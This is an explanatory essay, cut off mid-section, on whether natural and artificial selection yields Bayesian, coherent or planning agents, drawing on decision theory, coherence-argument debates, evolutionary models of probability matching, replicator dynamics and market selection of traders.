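# Does evolutionary search with limited computation produce Bayesian reasoners and long-term planners?

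## What the question asks, and why one might expect Bayesian planners

Natural selection and genetic algorithms both keep what performs well. Animals that find more food tend to leave more offspring. A genetic algorithm, a computer search modelled on evolution, scores a set of candidate programs, copies the best with small random changes, drops the rest and repeats. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes how an ideal agent would perform well under uncertainty. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, puts a value on each outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected value, looking as far ahead as the consequences reach. One might therefore expect enough selection to produce such agents, or something close to them.

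Limited computation can mean a limit on the search or on the agent it produces, though. A *selection process* is any search that keeps and varies candidates according to how well they perform. Its *search budget* is the number of candidates and generations it can try. The *agent budget* is the memory, time and energy the agent has for each decision. The two budgets can differ enormously. Bees evolved through a very long series of trials, but a honeybee choosing a flower has about a million neurons and perhaps a second or two. A search can also achieve results that no agent in it computes.

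### Consistent choice

The usual account of consistent choice comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. An agent chooses among lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome some probability. Write L ≽ M when the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M when it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M when it is indifferent. Write pL + (1−p)N for the compound lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The four von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are:

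- Completeness. The agent can compare any two lotteries: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity. Comparisons line up in an order: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity. No outcome is infinitely good or bad: if L ≽ M ≽ N, some probability p makes pL + (1−p)N ~ M.
- Independence. Mixing the same thing into both sides changes nothing: for any N and any p above zero, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

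An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Such an agent is *VNM-coherent*. An observer can write down u as a summary of the agent's preferences, even if u does not exist anywhere inside the agent. Each lottery's probabilities are given in advance, so the axioms do not determine how an agent forms beliefs.

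The standard argument for obeying them is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the added prestige outweighs the small loss in pay, but prefers C to A, because the pay gap between those two is large. A dean who knows this charges $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

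A candidate with some foresight escapes the pump. The candidate sees that swapping C for B will lead back to A minus the fees, so the candidate refuses the second swap and stops at C. Gustafsson therefore redesigns the pump. The candidate is first offered the chance to pay a small fee and keep A, which ends the offers. If the candidate declines, the next offer is to swap A for B, and if the candidate declines that too, the last is to swap A for C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where C would win over A. The middle offer is therefore really a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a fee, so the candidate pays to keep A, even though declining every offer would have kept it for free.

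The simple money pump takes money from an agent that looks one step ahead, and the redesigned pump does the same to a careful planner. Gustafsson thinks such arguments succeed for every VNM axiom except continuity, for which he finds only something close to a money-pump argument. An animal in a meadow can face a rough equivalent of a money pump. If it prefers patch A to B, B to C and C to A, it will circle among the three and use energy on each flight.

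### Beliefs and plans

*Bayes' rule* governs how evidence changes a probability. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e).

The prior P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before seeing the evidence e, and the posterior P(h | e) is its probability afterward. The evidence raises the probability of h to the extent that e is more likely under h than on average across hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

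In most real problems the thing that matters is hidden and keeps changing. The agent's *belief state* is then its probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has observed so far. Suppose the belief state is b, the agent takes action a, and it then observes o. The new belief in state s′ is proportional to

P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

The sum updates the old beliefs to account for the action's effects, and the factor in front weights the result by how well it fits the new observation. A belief state is useful because it compresses the agent's history. An agent with the right belief state can forget that history, because nothing else in it would improve the agent's choices.

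A *policy* is the rule that maps an agent's history of observations to its actions, and every agent has one, however it works inside. Some agents store a largely precomputed policy, as a reflex or a table, while others compute each action when they need it. *Planning* means choosing an action by working out the consequences of the alternatives when deciding. This requires a *world model*, which is internal structure that predicts what follows from each action. The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead the planner looks.

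A planner and an agent with a stored policy can behave identically for a lifetime. But the planner has to compute at every choice, while a stored policy requires computation in advance, because the evolutionary search has to find it by trial. If the world changes, a planner that learns of the change can act on it at once, while an agent with a fixed policy continues as before.

### A bee and two colours of flower

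A bee is in a meadow of blue and yellow flowers. Each flower is either full of nectar or empty, and the bee does not know how often each colour is full. Any of four mechanisms could control its behaviour.

The posterior bee keeps a full probability distribution over the fill rate of each colour. It starts with every rate equally likely, and after s full and f empty flowers of a colour its expected rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It visits the colour with the higher expected rate. The averaging bee keeps one number per colour, starting at 0.5, and moves it three tenths of the way towards 1 after a full flower or towards 0 after an empty one. This is a *delta rule*, which moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of the latest prediction error. The repeating bee stays with a colour after a full flower and switches after an empty one. It needs the least computation and is an example of a *heuristic*,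 a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. The planning bee works out which sequence of visits will bring in the most nectar, taking into account what it will learn on the way.

Suppose the three bees other than the planning bee break ties in favour of blue. Suppose also that the first blue flower is empty, the next four yellow flowers are full, and all the yellow flowers after that are empty.

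| Latest visit | Posterior bee (blue / yellow) | Averaging bee (blue / yellow) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | all three: blue |
| 1: blue, empty | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.50 | all three: yellow |
| 2: yellow, full | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.65 | all three: yellow |
| 5: yellow, full | 0.33 / 0.83 | 0.35 / 0.88 | all three: yellow |
| 6: yellow, empty | 0.33 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.62 | repeating bee: blue; others: yellow |
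| 8: yellow, empty | 0.33 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 0.30 | averaging bee: blue; posterior bee: yellow |

The three bees behave identically for six visits, so an observer who stopped there could call any of them a Bayesian. The repeating bee shows that it isn't one at the first empty yellow flower, and the averaging bee at the third. The posterior bee would have to find nine empty yellow flowers in a row before its estimate for yellow fell to its estimate for blue.

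Even those differences are limited evidence about whether a bee is Bayesian. The posterior bee is slow to leave because it assumes that fill rates never change. A Bayesian bee that expected meadows to change would discount old visits and leave earlier, perhaps about when the averaging bee does. With a small change, the averaging bee's estimates would also always equal the posterior bee's. It would need to count its visits n to a colour and move its estimate by 1/(n + 3) of the error instead of a fixed three tenths.

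An *explicit Bayesian* has internal variables that stand for probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and uses them to choose. An *as-if Bayesian* behaves as a Bayesian would, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. The line between them is not perfectly sharp. For example, a bee that stores an estimate and a counter for each colour has all the information in the full distribution, so one could fairly call those two numbers a compressed posterior. The distinction matters most where the simpler mechanism and Bayes' rule lead to different behaviour.

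Suppose a bee knows from long experience that blue flowers are full 55% of the time. It has never tried yellow, and gives a yellow flower a 50% chance of being full. If it considers only the next visit, it picks blue. With two visits left, choosing blue twice yields 1.10 full flowers on average. Trying yellow first yields 0.50 on the first visit. If that flower is full, the bee visits yellow again, now with a 2/3 chance of success, and if it is empty, the bee switches to blue at 0.55. The average total is about 1.108, so a bee that plans both visits tries yellow first, but gains less than a hundredth of a flower on average.

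The gain from trying yellow once and then settling on a colour grows with the number of visits left, from nearly half a flower over ten visits to almost six over a hundred. But a bee could inherit the rule "try a new colour once, and stay if it is rewarding". If selection produced this rule, the bees in this example would explore much as planners do, without working anything out.

Biologists face the same ambiguity with the bacterium *E. coli*. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the independent AI researcher John Wentworth points out that they routinely describe it as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions, but their working models of the cell are simple dynamical systems with some feedback loops. Sensors on the cell's surface register whether sugar levels have been rising or falling. If they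 are rising, the cell keeps swimming. If they are falling, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Bacteria in a tray will converge on a sugar cube dropped into it. Wentworth complains that nobody has a reliable way to derive the goals and models biologists talk about from the low-level dynamics.

### The argument from selection

One might expect selection to produce coherent agents. An agent whose choices break the axioms of expected utility theory will, in some situations, lose energy, time or money that it could have kept without giving up anything else. Reproduction or a test score depends on these resources, so selection removes the agents that end up with less. On this argument, nobody can exploit the agents that remain, and an observer can describe them as maximising expected utility.

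In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) distinguishes three ways this pressure could reach an agent. The agent might notice its own inconsistency and reform, the process that makes the agent might favour consistent versions, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. Natural selection works in the last two ways, neither of which requires the animal to notice its inconsistency. Grace analyses only self-reform in detail and expects the others to be similar.

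The argument has weaknesses even if the theorems are correct. An inconsistency does no harm unless the environment presents the choices that expose it. A more consistent variant also has to arise within the search budget, and there are limits on what evolution can find. Finally, the machinery for consistency has to save more resources than it uses. A bee that burned more sugar computing consistent preferences than it would have lost through inconsistent ones would be outcompeted.

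Wentworth has tried to turn this style of argument into a research programme. His *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as, roughly, a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across some broad class of environments. Natural selection, machine-learning training and economic profitability count as selection processes. He describes a kind of agent by its components, how they connect to each other and to the environment, and how that abstract description relates to the physical system. A theorem can show that one strategy does strictly worse than another without mentioning selection. One then expects selection to find the better strategy, all else equal.

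The coherence theorems are his leading example. On his account, they show that any strategy no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximising Bayesian expected utility. The components are a utility function and a probability distribution, but the link to the physical agent is only what he calls "behavioral equivalence". Even if the argument goes through completely, then, it delivers an as-if Bayesian. (Other results in the programme do concern internal structure, among them theorems on when good performance requires a world model.)

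In a comment under the post, Wentworth accepts the form of the argument from evolution to human utility maximisation, but says that humans lack a utility function because the theorems' implicit assumptions are "too strong to apply to humans". DragonGod, a reviewer on the same page, says the theorems assume that preferences are complete, stay fixed over time, and do not depend on how the agent reached its present position.

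Financial markets show how much the assumption about paths matters. They are about as close as anything to a system from which nobody can extract free money, so by the coherence theorems they should have a utility function. Wentworth told AXRP that economists have shown that in general they do not. Imagine a market whose traders together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. The rate at which the market will then exchange one share for the other depends on the trades in between, because those trades determined whether traders who favour Apple or those who favour Google became wealthier. The market's preferences can therefore differ even when its total holdings are the same, and still nobody can extract free money from it. Wentworth suggests that a committee of utility maximisers may be a better model for systems with this kind of internal state. The programme has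 moved slowly. Some two years after the post, another commenter, Thomas Kwa, had seen little new research on selection theorems.

### What coherence leaves open

A more basic objection is that the theorems are true but do not constrain behaviour. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that every policy maximises some utility function. For any history h and action a, let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take a after h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1, the maximum, at every step. By this construction, a robot that only twitches is a perfect utility maximiser, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, because neither has conflicting preferences.

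The construction works because U ranges over entire histories. If U ranged only over snapshots of the world, such as how much nectar is in the hive, the construction could fit far fewer behaviours. Shah replies that the theorems give no reason to assume preferences over snapshots. He makes an exception for an agent that explicitly represents a utility function, which is a fact about its mechanism that an as-if description leaves out. Such a function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the agent, and he expects simple functions mostly to produce behaviour that looks goal-directed.

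Grace replies first that coherence matters if it makes some behaviours more likely than others, even if it rules none out. Second, whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual internal preferences, which an observer's charitable reconstruction can get wrong. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then accepts $1 off for giving up everything except the evenings. One can invent a utility function for which that sequence is ideal. But if the program values only its owner's gym access and money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it ends up paying a dollar a week more for less access than it started with, and the inconsistency needs fixing.

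Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, many people still violate independence in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) also accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between VNM coherence and goals.

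A further reply applies to evolved agents, because selection supplies an outside standard. A bee that values flying in circles, and flies in them, is coherent but starves. Where the score counts nectar or offspring, selection removes most of the odd utility functions over histories that Shah's construction allows. This is a good reply, but it relies on the score instead of coherence, so it implies nothing about choices that never affected the score. Shah allows for this. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and adds that this is an empirical fact about the processes that build agents. Commenting on Wentworth's post, he says that coherence arguments need some extra assumption, such as a resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. Energy may be such a resource for many animals.

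The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. People in AI safety often cite theorems for this claim. The VNM theorem connects axioms about preferences to an expected-utility representation and does not cover losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but Thornley objects that they depend on substantive assumptions, which might be false.

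Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly spoiled A, but cannot rank a third option B against either. It might swap A for B and then B for the spoiled A, ending up with something worse than it started with. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. An agent that follows this rule is safe from every money pump of this type and never has to act against its preferences, yet it still has no utility function. Gustafsson's pumps rely on the principle that only the options still ahead should guide a choice, which Thornley's rule violates. Whether that makes the agent irrational is a philosophical question, but selection acts on losses, and the agent avoids these losses. It does so by letting its past affect its choices, as the market does through shifts in wealth. This requires memory, which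 counts against the agent budget.

The expectation that selection yields Bayesian planners therefore combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that selection favours coherent choice, which an experimenter can test from behaviour alone by offering an animal or a program the right sets of options. The second is that selection favours explicit probabilities. Testing this means looking inside the agent, or finding situations like the run of empty yellow flowers, in which Bayes' rule and a rule that needs less computation lead to different behaviour. The third is that selection favours long-range planning, which an experimenter can test by changing the world in a way that a stored policy could not already account for. An agent can have any one of these traits without the others. The posterior bee has explicit probabilities but plans only one visit ahead, and a classical chess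 program searches many moves ahead without assigning a probability to anything.

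## Populations that update by Bayes' rule while their members do not

An inherited rule can match the probabilities of the world exactly, even if the animal that carries it has no beliefs. Brennan and Lo (2012) show this with a simple model in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*. Each animal lives for one generation, chooses once between actions a and b, leaves offspring and dies. It chooses a with probability f, which it inherits unchanged from its only parent, and it cannot observe or learn anything. Action a produces x offspring and action b produces y. Both numbers depend on the weather, which is the same for every animal in a generation.

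In a large population of animals with the same f, a fraction f of them take action a. The size of the population therefore changes from one generation to the next by

nₜ = nₜ₋₁ · (f·x + (1−f)·y).

Growth factors multiply over generations, so their logarithms add up. By the law of large numbers, the average of those logarithms settles down to its expected value:

(1/T) · log n_T → E[log(f·x + (1−f)·y)].

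The type of animal with the highest expected log growth outgrows every other type exponentially. Always choosing a is best if the average of y/x is at most 1, and always choosing b is best if the average of x/y is at most 1. Otherwise the best f is between 0 and 1.

### Shared weather and separate weather

In Brennan and Lo's example, individuals choose where to nest. A nest in the valley (action a) produces three offspring if the weather is sunny, but floods and produces none if it rains. A nest on the plateau (action b) produces none in the sun and three in the rain. The chance of sun is 0.75. Always nesting in the valley gives the most expected offspring, 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, but it guarantees extinction because the first rain floods every nest.

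The expected log growth of type f is 0.75·log(3f) + 0.25·log(3(1−f)), which is highest at f = 0.75, where 0.75/f = 0.25/(1−f). In the long run, this type multiplies by 3 × 0.75^0.75 × 0.25^0.25 ≈ 1.71 per generation. The table compares five types, and its last two columns come from Brennan and Lo's simulation, which started with ten animals of each type.

| f | Expected offspring | Long-run growth per generation | Population at generation 13 | Population at generation 25 |
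|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.05 | × 0.85 | 87 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | × 1.50 | 462 | 61,131 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | × 1.71 | 31,149 | 173,996,290 |
| 0.90 | 2.10 | × 1.56 | 435 | 7,203,495 |
| 1.00 | 2.25 | × 0 | 15,943,230 | 0 |

The valley-only type had a remarkable run of luck, since thirteen sunny generations in a row have only about a 2% chance. It was far ahead until it disappeared in generation 14. (The simulation seems to have drawn the weather separately for each type, because the 0.90 type shrank by 70% in generation 9 while the valley-only type tripled. This doesn't affect the long-run growth rates.)

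The expected number of offspring is misleading here because almost all of it comes from one very unlikely future. After 25 generations, the expected size of the valley-only population is about 6 billion, but there is only a roughly 1 in 1,300 chance that any animals are left. This happens if it never rained, in which case there would be over 8 trillion.

Now suppose that each nest has its own weather, still with a 75% chance of sun. In every generation about three quarters of the valley nests succeed, so the population multiplies by about 2.25f + 0.75(1−f). This increases linearly with f, so the valley-only type grows fastest, multiplying by about 2.25 per generation. Each animal faces the same odds as before, but its success no longer coincides with its neighbours' success.

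*Probability matching* means choosing each option as often as it is the right one. People do it when they guess the tosses of a biased coin, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the more likely side. Brennan and Lo note that researchers have also observed it in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, and suggest that it has a common evolutionary origin in shared risks.

However, the model gives exact matching only for fairly extreme payoffs. If a nest in the wrong place produces half an offspring on average instead of none, the best f rises to 0.85. If it produces one, the best f is 1, with no randomising. The model also assumes that each animal makes only one choice in its lifetime. An animal that forages on hundreds of days and turns its total food into offspring would average out most of the good and bad weather within its own life, even if its neighbours had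 the same weather, so it would do best by nearly always choosing the better option. Shared risk is therefore a good explanation for variation in a one-time decision, such as when a seed germinates, but a weaker one for matching in a long series of small choices.

### What an individual would have to maximise

An animal that nests in the valley has a 75% chance of three offspring and a 25% chance of none, whether or not it has the same weather as the other animals there. A utility function over its own number of offspring must therefore rank the valley and the plateau the same way in both cases. But selection favours nesting only in the valley when each animal's weather is independent, and a mixture of the two sites when the weather is shared, so no such function can describe what selection favours in both cases.

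Mixing is by itself hard to explain as maximizing expected utility. If an animal chooses the valley with probability f, its expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the two pure choices, so mixing can never be better than the better one. The economist Arthur Robson showed in the 1990s that preferences shaped by shared risk need not fit expected utility theory.

Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, propose a way for an individual to compensate. Long-run fitness plays out over more generations than any animal lives, so an animal has to go by short-run quantities such as hunger, survival or number of offspring. If it maximises the average of these, it takes too many risks. In the simplest case, when the mean number of offspring is μ and its variance across generations σ² is small, long-run log growth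 is approximately

log μ − σ²/(2μ²).

The second term is the loss due to variation, which an animal ignores if it looks only at averages. For populations with several age groups, Price and Jones use an equivalent approximation that the population biologist Shripad Tuljapurkar derived.

Their correction distorts the probabilities. With outcomes ranked from best to worst, θᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as outcome i. The animal gives outcome i the weight w(θᵢ) − w(θᵢ₋₁) in place of its true probability. If w(θ) is never above θ, the animal is pessimistic, and gives too little weight to good outcomes and too much to bad ones. For example, a strategy that leaves three offspring in half of all generations and one in the other half has a mean of 2, but grows by a factor of only √3 ≈ 1.73 per generation. An animal that weights the good outcome at 0.37 instead of 0.5 values this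 strategy at 1.73, and so correctly prefers one that reliably leaves 1.8. This kind of weighting violates the independence axiom, as many people do in the Allais paradox.

Price and Jones give the example of herders in northern Kenya. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, even counting droughts, but the herders keep mixed herds and move towards camels as they get richer. A household with a mixed herd of mostly camels has a nearly 70% chance of long-term survival, compared with 0.4% for a household with only goats.

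The argument supports the need for some correction for risk more clearly than it supports pessimism as the correction. In the example of three offspring or one, an animal could keep its probabilities undistorted and get the same ranking by maximising the expected logarithm of its offspring. Price and Jones rule this out by assumption, since their value functions can only convert food and other resources into survival and fertility. The right amount of pessimism also depends on which gambles the animal faces, so a weighting that selection tuned in one environment could be wrong in another.

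Another reply, associated with the biologist Alan Grafen and the philosopher Samir Okasha, keeps expected utility but changes what the utility measures. On this view, an individual should maximise its expected *relative* fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average. Suppose 75% of the population nests in the valley. When it is sunny, the average is 2.25 offspring, so a valley nest scores 3/2.25 = 1.33. When it rains, the average is 0.75, so a plateau nest scores 3/0.75 = 4. The expected scores are 0.75 × 1.33 = 1 for the valley and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the plateau. If 90% nested in the valley instead, the valley's expected score would fall to 0.83 and the plateau's would rise to 2.5. Offspring add more to relative fitness when others have few, so an individual that maximises expected relative fitness will move towards the mixture that selection favours. Brennan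 and Lo's condition for the best f amounts to the two expected scores being equal.

This makes the formalism work, but an animal's utility now depends on what all the others do, which it usually can't observe. And once the population has reached the 75% mixture, every type has an expected relative fitness of 1, including a rare mutant that always nests in the valley. The mutant's expected share of the population stays constant across generations, but the first rain still wipes it out. Expected relative fitness is therefore enough to identify the right mixture, but log growth is needed to explain why a lineage that departs from it disappears.

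### Inherited rules that match a posterior

The nesting animals so far ignore all evidence. Lo and Zhang (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, let them respond to it. A type is now a whole policy f(S), which gives a probability of choosing a for every possible set of observations S. Long-run growth is an average over those observations, so the best policy maximises the expected log growth separately for each one:

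f*(S) = the f that maximises E[log(f·x + (1−f)·y) | S].

The expectation uses the probabilities of the outcomes given S, which are the posterior probabilities from Bayes' rule. In the nesting example, f*(S) is the posterior probability of sun.

Suppose the morning is cloudy before 80% of rainy days and 20% of sunny ones. The posterior probability of sun is 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43 after a cloudy morning and 0.60/0.65 ≈ 0.92 after a clear one. Selection among animals with two inherited numbers, one for each kind of morning, favours the pair 0.43 and 0.92. This raises long-run growth from 1.71 to about 1.98 per generation. The winners act as if they were Bayesians, but they carry only two numbers and a detector for clouds. Lo and Zhang say explicitly that their animals need no ability to reason or to represent a probability, and that the result has "the appearance—but not the reality" of Bayesian inference.

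If each nest has its own weather, the same animals should stop randomising and always nest on the plateau after a cloudy morning and in the valley after a clear one, because those choices give more expected offspring. Lo and Zhang credit Okasha with the general result that, when risks are independent, selection favours the policy that maximises expected offspring given the evidence.

The derivation assumes that the best policy is already in the population. A policy made up of two numbers is easy to find by trial and error. But a policy with a separate response to each possible sequence of ten sunny or rainy days needs 1,024 numbers, and selection can rarely test most of them. When search is limited, a mechanism that computes a response from the sequence might be easier to find than a full table, but it need not use Bayes' rule.

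Lo and Zhang also ask how much of the past such an animal should use. In their simulations, the state of the environment is a weighted sum of a random walk, which drifts without limit, and a process that depends on its own last k values. The animals average the last m states, with no penalty for a larger m, and convert the result into a probability of choosing a. Lo and Zhang ran this for 30,000 generations, 50 times for each environment, to find the m that gave the fastest growth. With very little drift, the best m was equal to k. It fell as drift increased, and in most of the environments they tried, the best animals used only the last one or two states.

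The result is partly due to the averaging rule, which gives every remembered state equal weight, so an animal using it does better to forget the old ones. A Bayesian that knew how the environment drifted would give old states less weight, and could never do worse by remembering more of them if memory used no resources. Lo and Zhang acknowledge that animals need not use their averaging rule. They show that a short memory can be the best way to compensate for a crude rule, which is relevant to any agent too limited to use a better one.

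In a second set of calculations, gathering information does reduce reproduction. Each sample indicates the current climate correctly with probability q, and taking m samples divides an animal's number of offspring by 1 + ηm. With q = 0.8 and η = 0.02, fifty samples only halve the number of offspring, but growth is fastest with three. When samples are nearly worthless, it is best to take none, and when they are nearly perfect, one is enough.

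### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

The animals in Brennan and Lo's model never change their minds, but the population does. Let sᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to type i, Fᵢ the number of offspring per member of that type, and F̄ the average over the whole population. The *replicator equation*, a standard model of selection, gives the new share. Bayes' rule has the same form:

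sᵢ′ = sᵢ · Fᵢ / F̄

P(hᵢ | e) = P(hᵢ) · P(e | hᵢ) / P(e)

*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matches each term of the replicator equation to a term in Bayes' rule. A type's old share of the population corresponds to the prior, its fitness to the likelihood, the population's average fitness to the total probability of the evidence, and the type's new share to the posterior. The statistician Cosma Shalizi found the same correspondence independently.

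In the nesting example, type f leaves 3f offspring per member in the sun and 3(1−f) in the rain. The 3 cancels out of the shares, so they change exactly as a statistician's beliefs would if the hypotheses were "the chance of sun is 0.20", "the chance of sun is 0.50" and so on. Here are the five types again, starting from equal shares.

| Type, or hypothesis about the chance of sun | Share at the start | After sun | After sun, then rain |
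|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fraction of all animals that choose the valley next | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The bottom row is also the probability the statistician would give to sun the next day. One rainy day refutes the hypothesis that it never rains, and kills every animal of the corresponding type. The population therefore carries a well-calibrated and constantly revised estimate of the weather, although each member's tendency is fixed from birth to death.

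With other payoffs, an animal's behaviour may not match the hypothesis its type corresponds to. If a nest in the wrong place leaves one offspring, type f leaves 1 + 2f offspring per member in the sun and 3 − 2f in the rain. These add up to 4 for every f, so type f corresponds to the hypothesis that the chance of sun is (1 + 2f)/4. The type that always nests in the valley now corresponds to a chance of 0.75, which is why it wins. Someone who inferred the animals' "beliefs" from their choices would conclude that the winners were certain of sun.

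The match in form is weaker evidence about evolution in general than it may seem. Harper points out that Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator equation. A type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, as when too many bees visit the same flowers, but the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe the alternatives. According to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), Shalizi himself stressed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation and not the other way round. The equation describes the shares of any quantities that grow in proportion to their size, including the balances of savings accounts with different interest rates, which involve no inference.

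The match also requires an infinite population without mutation. Mutation moves some of the population from one type to another between rounds of selection. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) compares selection with mutation to filtering, the repeated estimation of a hidden state that changes over time. Mutation corresponds to the step in the belief-state formula that spreads probability among states to allow for change. This helps explain why a population with some mutation can recover when the climate shifts, while without mutation a type that has died out would never return. But a Bayesian spreads its beliefs according to how it thinks the world changes, and mutations need not follow the same pattern.

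A population's updating by Bayes' rule does not determine what goes on inside each animal. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) distinguishes models in which the players reason by Bayes' rule, and selection acts on their strategies as usual, from models in which the replicator equation itself performs the update. In the second kind of model, the types could be coins with different biases.

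### Which traders survive

Economists have long made a similar argument about markets, with wealth in place of offspring. Traders with bad beliefs lose money to traders with good ones, so the rational traders eventually hold the wealth and set the prices.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses a standard model in which one of several states occurs in each period, and each asset pays out in only one state. If a trader puts a fraction α of its wealth into the asset that pays out, and that asset's price is p, the trader's share of all wealth changes from w to w · α/p. The price is the average of all traders' α, weighted by wealth. This is Bayes' rule again, with bets in place of likelihoods and the price in place of the total probability of the evidence.

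Among traders with fixed bets, the one whose bets α are closest to the true probabilities q wins. Closeness is measured by relative entropy, the sum over states of q · log(q/α), so the best bet is α = q. A trader who wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible should therefore "bet its beliefs". If it believes the chance of sun is 75%, it should put 75% of its wealth on sun. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule, and it follows from the same calculation as the nesting example, applied to money.

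Accurate beliefs aren't sufficient, because traders' wealth depends on how they bet. Suppose one trader knows that the chance of sun is 75% but cautiously bets 60% on it, while another wrongly believes the chance is 70% and bets 70%. The second will end up with nearly all the wealth. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises an early result by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise expected log wealth eventually hold all of it. If nobody does so, the most accurate traders need not be the most prosperous.

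*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) covers the case where traders also choose how much to save, and each maximises expected utility given its own beliefs. In complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event, survival then depends only on beliefs and patience, and no longer on attitudes to risk. Among equally patient traders, those with correct beliefs survive, which Sandroni had shown in a more specific model.

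Their survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) gives the intuition with two traders who disagree about the chance of sun. Over an infinite future, they expect different long-run frequencies of sunny days. Each considers the other's frequency impossible, so it sells all its consumption in futures with that frequency to buy more in futures with its own. The trader whose expected frequency occurs therefore ends up with all the consumption.

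Markets of this kind also select among ways of learning. A Bayesian whose prior includes the truth does better than a comparable non-Bayesian, and a Bayesian with fewer unknown quantities to estimate does better than one with more. Easley and colleagues find this success fragile. They define a trader's *regret* as its shortfall in log wealth compared with the best fixed bet in hindsight. They prove that a trader survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A Bayesian who considers a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth has constant expected regret. Algorithms that minimise regret without a prior have regret that grows with the logarithm of time, so they vanish when competing against this Bayesian.

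However, if every hypothesis on the Bayesian's list is even slightly wrong, its regret grows in proportion to time and the Bayesian vanishes. The same happens if it makes small random errors in weighing its prior against new data. Some markets would therefore select an algorithm with no prior instead of a nearly perfect Bayesian. One remedy Easley and colleagues propose is to keep the weight on each hypothesis from falling too close to zero, so that it can recover if the world changes, much as mutation keeps rare types available.

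It is also hard to tell from the bets alone which kind of trader has won, because exponential weights, a common regret-minimising algorithm, with suitable settings makes exactly the same bets as a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities.

Selection for accurate traders can fail completely in incomplete markets, where some bets are unavailable. Blume and Easley describe a market in which some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and push up its price. The rational traders see that saving at this price is a poor deal, so they consume more now and save less. This is the best choice given their preferences, but their share of wealth shrinks towards zero while the optimists keep saving. In a complete market, the rational traders could have bet directly against the optimists' mistake. Sandroni points out that traders with correct beliefs and logarithmic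 utility do well even in incomplete markets, because their preferences are close to what the market selects for.

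## Animals whose choices break the axioms of rational choice

Few animals choose the same thing every time, so tests of consistent choice compare proportions. Biologists usually check three conditions:

- *Transitivity*. Animals that choose A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, should also choose A over C more than half the time. In a stricter version, A's majority over C should be at least as large as either of the other two majorities.
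- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). The ratio of A choices to B choices should stay the same when a third option becomes available.
- *Regularity*. A new option should never increase the share of choices that go to an old one.

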